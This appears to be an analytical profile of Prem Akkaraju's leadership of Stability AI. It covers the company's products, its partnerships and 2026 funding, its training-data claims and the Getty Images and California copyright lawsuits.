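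Akkaraju had promised to "continue to release the most cutting-edge open models for the community", and he has kept that promise better in audio than in images. The company released Stable Diffusion 3.5 later in 2024, but SiliconANGLE's *Major record labels, AMD back $76M round for Stability AI* (2026) still listed it as the newest open image generator almost two years later. In April 2026 the company launched Brand Studio, a cloud service that marketing teams use to generate and edit images.

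Stability AI released Stable Audio 3.0, a family of four music models, in May 2026. Three have open weights, and customers pay to use the fourth over the internet. The models can generate up to six minutes and 20 seconds of audio, and musicians can use them through a plug-in for their recording software.

The licence for a model with open weights can still require a business to pay. On its website, the company offers a "Self-Hosted License" for customers who run the models on their own machines, and separate access to models on the company's servers. Akkaraju has therefore kept open weights, but the company now promotes tools and services for professionals more than its other products.

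Four large companies signed partnerships with Stability AI in 2025:

- **WPP**, the marketing group, became a partner and investor in March. Tech.eu's *Stability AI* dates its investment to March 5 and gives no amount. Nicol-Schwarz saw the agreement as confirming the move towards paying business customers.
- **Electronic Arts**, the video game publisher, agreed to work with Stability AI on technology. It hopes to use the company's image models to speed up its game designers' work.
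- **Universal Music Group** formed an alliance in October to develop music tools together. An anonymous summary of the press release on 4o4-ai.pages.dev adds that Stability AI's researchers would work with Universal's artists to find out what they needed.
- **Warner Music Group** announced a partnership in November to develop what the companies called responsible, artist-friendly tools.

Music Business Worldwide's *Universal, Sony, Warner join $76M funding round in Stability AI* gives the dates for the two record companies. These agreements show that Akkaraju could win over large media companies, which he had failed to do with the Screening Room. They are weaker evidence of sales, because the coverage does not report what any of the partners pay, and three of the four agreements are mainly plans to develop or test something.

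### The 2026 funding round

On August 25, 2026, Stability AI (2026) announced a $76 million Series B, its second round of share sales under Akkaraju. Three of those partners, Electronic Arts, Universal and Warner, became shareholders. The other new investors were AMD Ventures, Pacific Alliance Ventures and Sony Music Group, which had no announced partnership with the company. Music Week's *Stability AI secures $76m in new funding with all three majors* reported that Stability AI was believed to be the first AI company to sell shares to all three major record groups in a single round.

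Coatue, Greycroft, Kadmos Capital, Parker and Schmidt invested again. The announcement lists Akkaraju, Lightspeed and Sound Ventures as existing backers but not as participants in the new round. It also names Cameron as an existing investor, so he has a financial interest in the company as well as a board seat.

Thomas Laffont, Coatue's co-founder, joined the board at the same time. The other directors were Akkaraju, Parker, Cameron and Settle. Bryant was no longer listed, so Laffont seems to have taken Coatue's seat. Coatue's continued support is perhaps the best sign of confidence in Akkaraju, because the firm knew the company well and had fallen out with its previous chief executive. It also had an earlier investment to protect.

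The company said it had raised a total of $232 million under Akkaraju, including the two share rounds and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. That figure excludes the $101 million or more that investors put in under Mostaque. Without the Series B, the total is $156 million. If the press was right about the $80 million in June 2024, the company raised roughly another $76 million between the two announcements. It has not said how much of that came from convertible notes or when it issued them. Any notes outstanding in December 2024 would contradict Akkaraju's statement that the company had no debt.

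Stability AI was losing more than $10 million a month in early 2024. The $156 million total would have covered a shortfall of only about $6 million a month over the next 26 months, so unless the company had other sources of cash, it must have reduced the gap between its spending and its income. Some of the improvement would have come from escaping its old cloud contracts, and the rest from higher sales or lower costs.

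The funding does not show that Stability AI is profitable, because a company can raise money either to expand or to cover continuing losses. Stability AI did not publish its revenue or earnings with the announcement. It did not disclose a valuation either, so it is unclear whether investors value it at more or less than the $1 billion of 2022. The record companies and Electronic Arts may also have invested for reasons other than the expected return, such as early access to the tools or a say in how Stability AI develops them.

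In December 2026, the August round was still the first news item on the company's homepage. At an event in September, Akkaraju predicted that within a year Stability AI's tools would be essential to making all music, according to Cheng (2026) in *Stability AI CEO*.

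## What he says about AI, artists and copyright

Akkaraju made his prediction about music on September 29, 2026, at AI Creator Day, a conference TheWrap held at UCLA. The claim that the company's tools would be essential to "all" music comes from the headline of Cheng's article, and Akkaraju may have put it less strongly on stage. Taken literally, the prediction will almost certainly prove false, since many musicians will still be recording without AI in September 2027.

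That day he said Stability AI builds no application or model without experts in the field, adding, "I find it incomprehensible creating creator tools without creators." He had made the same point in December 2024, at the Fortune conference where he described the company's recovery. Speaking about James Cameron's place on the board, he asked how he was supposed to build tools for artists "without an artist as a partner at the highest level of the company".

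### Replacing or assisting artists

In the 2024 talk, which Fortune recorded, Akkaraju said he and Sean Parker had looked for a way to make film, television, games and advertising "more efficient" with AI. He was most specific about film. Some video models turn a written description into a finished clip, but professionals build a shot from separate elements and then combine them into one image. Akkaraju said Stability AI was working on the elements. An effects artist would still have to choose and assemble them. This design is better evidence that he wants to assist artists than his general statements are.

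However, the people he described consulting were mostly directors. He said that when people asked how he had known which products to build at Weta, as they often did, he told them, "I just asked the directors what they wanted." Directors benefit when effects become faster and cheaper, but the animators and compositors whose hours the tools save may not. If a tool halves the work in a shot, a studio could employ fewer artists or make more shots, and Akkaraju did not say in the talk which he expected.

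Stability AI has also hired Rob Legato, an effects specialist, as its chief pipeline architect, to match its research to the needs of the effects industry. Legato said the company's tool was "designed to elevate creativity rather than replace it" (Stability AI, *Introducing Our New Chief Pipeline Architect, Robert Legato*). The company took this position before Akkaraju arrived. Brooks, its head of public policy, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI was "a tool, not a substitute for creators" (Brooks, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*).

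There is little independent evidence about AI's effect on jobs. *The Limits of Disruption*, an academic study that draws on news coverage from early 2025 and interviews with visual effects practitioners, calls AI's implications for their field "underexamined".

Akkaraju talked more about audiences at TED AI in San Francisco in 2025. According to Goldfisher's *The Storyteller's Gap*, he called storytelling "the greatest invention in human history" and said that great ideas are lost for lack of money, time or technology. He said AI would close this gap and let anyone become a co-creator. For example, a viewer might put on a headset, enter a personal version of the Mahabharata, the ancient Indian epic, and shape its world as they explore it.

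This is harder to reconcile with his assurances to professionals. Much of a film's budget pays specialists, so a technology that lets people make films without that money would also let them do without many of the specialists. Perhaps he expects amateurs to make new kinds of work while studios keep hiring crews, but Goldfisher's short account does not address this.

### Training data and payment

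Akkaraju gave his fullest account of training data to the Financial Times in July 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI is developing a legit ‘opt in’ artist marketplace* quotes the interview at length. He said Stability AI used "free-to-use data, as well as some bespoke license deals", and called this "the right way".

Akkaraju does not define "free-to-use" in the quoted passages. If he meant work out of copyright, or work its owners have released for any purpose, few artists would object. If he meant anything people can view on the web without paying, he was describing the practice artists are suing over.

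He also defended how the models learn, saying that the AI is "inspired by billions of images at one time", does not duplicate anything, and produces work that "has to be novel by definition". Brooks had argued similarly in 2023 that models learn the relationships between words, concepts and visual features. This is a reasonable description of what training is meant to do, but training does not guarantee novel work. Four months after the interview, a court in London found that older versions of Stable Diffusion had sometimes reproduced Getty Images' watermark.

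When asked about paying artists, Akkaraju said, "should they be compensated? Of course", but he left open how much. The interviewer suggested something like Spotify for training data, and he replied that Stability AI was already working on a marketplace where artists could upload work, agree to its use in training and receive payment from Stability AI and other developers. He also proposed a "Shazam for images", modelled on the app that identifies songs, to recognise pictures by a digital fingerprint.

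In December 2026 the menus on Stability AI's homepage did not include a marketplace, although the company may still be developing one. The opt-in scheme he described would pay for future training, so it would not compensate artists whose pictures were already used to train older models. Artists also could not charge much if developers could still train on similar pictures from the web for free.

He did not think the artists' campaign against scraping (the automated copying of material from websites) had "that profound of an impact on what we do".

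### Licensed music

Stability AI makes a much stronger claim about its music models, saying that it trained the Stable Audio family "exclusively on licensed data". This appears in the unsigned part of its November 2025 announcement of the Warner partnership. Music Week's *UMG signs another AI deal*, on the Universal partnership, has almost the same sentence, which is therefore probably company text too and does not confirm the claim. In his signed remarks on the two deals, Akkaraju said that the company puts "the artist at the center" and that Warner shared its "Artist First ethos", but he did not mention training data in either.

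The record companies' behaviour gives the claim some support. Universal, Sony and Warner sued the AI music companies Suno and Udio in June 2024, alleging that they had trained on recordings without permission. All three have since bought shares in Stability AI, which they would be unlikely to do if they suspected it of the same thing. But the statements about licensed data date from 2025, before the release of Stable Audio 3.0, and the homepage now describes the company's audio models more vaguely, as "commercially-safe".

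The claim covers only music. By Akkaraju's own account, licensed material was just part of the company's training data in 2025. Bargaining power probably explains much of the difference, since a few large companies own most commercial recordings and can afford to sue, while illustrators mostly work alone. If the claim is right about the whole Stable Audio family, the company also started training those models only on licensed data before Akkaraju became chief executive.

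Ed Newton-Rex, who led the development of Stable Audio, is one of the company's best-informed critics. He resigned in November 2023 because he disagreed with its opinion that training on copyrighted work is "fair use", the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. *Stability AI's outgoing head of audio reckons GenAI is broken* (Smith, 2023) described him as a leading voice for creators in the dispute over copyright and pay.

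His objection is hard to dismiss because he had run the part of the company that says it licensed its data. American courts also consider whether copying damages the market for the original, and an image generator can compete directly with the illustrators whose work it learned from. The company's reply, given by both Brooks and Akkaraju, is that a model learns general patterns and does not store or repeat particular works, which answers the charge of copying better than the charge of unfair competition.

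### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in Britain and the United States, alleging that the company had used 12 million images without permission or payment. The early versions of Stable Diffusion, which were trained on images gathered from the web, came out before Akkaraju joined, but the London case went to trial while he was chief executive.

Before the end of the trial, Getty dropped its main claims, which were over the training and the images the model produced. This also ended a related claim about its database. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty accepted it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

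That left secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" of a protected work. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were such a copy because making them in Britain would have infringed its copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this on November 4, 2025, holding that a model that does not store the photographs is not a copy of them. Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim, over the older models that reproduced its watermark.

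The ruling therefore leaves open whether British law allows a company to train on copyrighted images without a licence. In a second judgment that December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith said she wanted the court's order to record that Getty's other claims "were fought all the way to closing submissions and then abandoned", so that nobody could later suggest she had decided them.

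She also gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement, a question she said has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). Getty argues that something can be an "infringing copy" even if it never contained a copy. There is a practical case for this reading, because otherwise a developer could train a model abroad, in ways that British law might forbid, and then offer it freely in Britain. But the reading stretches the word "copy" to cover an object with no copy in it.

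Smith refused Stability AI permission to appeal against the trade mark finding. The company could still ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty's appeal was due before that court in 2026, and Hogan Lovells lists it as pending.

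### The California lawsuits

Getty's American case was still pending in a federal court in Northern California at the time of the London ruling, according to Mondaq. That court may have to address the question of training, which Getty abandoned in London.

Three illustrators, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, brought a class action against Stability AI and two other companies in January 2023 over the use of their work to train AI models. Because a class action is brought on behalf of many others in the same position, losing could cost Stability AI far more than three artists' claims would. Music Business Worldwide still listed the case among the lawsuits facing the company in July 2025.

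Evox Productions, which photographs cars, has filed a newer suit. It alleges that Stability AI, the AI company Runway and the online art community DeviantArt trained image generators on at least 100,000 of its pictures without permission (Law360, *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*).

### Open weights

Akkaraju promised in June 2024 to keep releasing open models. His talk that December may partly explain why he values them. He said that five million people were working with Stability AI's models, and that the company's creditors had agreed to new terms because they saw it as "too important to the ecosystem to fail".

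Akkaraju said that Stable Diffusion had made 80% of "every single image" his audience saw in 2023, which cannot be right. According to his TED AI speaker page, the model made more than 80% of the AI-generated images online that year, which is more believable.

He also said he tended to agree that foundation models, the large general models that other products depend on, are "a race to the bottom" when a company sells them alone. He thought the money was in the applications built on them. On that view, Stability AI loses little by publishing a model's weights if doing so brings in users who later pay for licences and tools. Brooks had argued from the public interest in 2023, telling the Senate that open technology promotes transparency and competition. Akkaraju mentioned neither in the talk.

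Open weights would also complicate the marketplace he described in 2025. If an artist agreed to the use of a picture and later changed their mind, Stability AI could leave the picture out of its next model, but it could not recall copies of the current model that people had already downloaded.

### Safety and misuse

Stability AI calls its music models "commercially safe", apparently meaning that customers can use the results without much risk of a copyright claim. Preventing harmful uses, such as sexual abuse imagery or deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people), is a separate problem.

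Open weights make that problem harder. A company can check requests and block images on its own servers, but people who run a model on their own computers can often remove such filters. The licence for early Stable Diffusion prohibited unlawful, exploitative or misleading use. Such a licence gives the company grounds to act against someone who breaks it, if it can find them.

Akkaraju did not discuss misuse, regulation or catastrophic risk in his December 2024 talk, where the questions were mainly about the company's finances and plans. Music Business Worldwide's account of his 2025 interview has no remarks on these subjects either, so neither source shows what he thinks about them.
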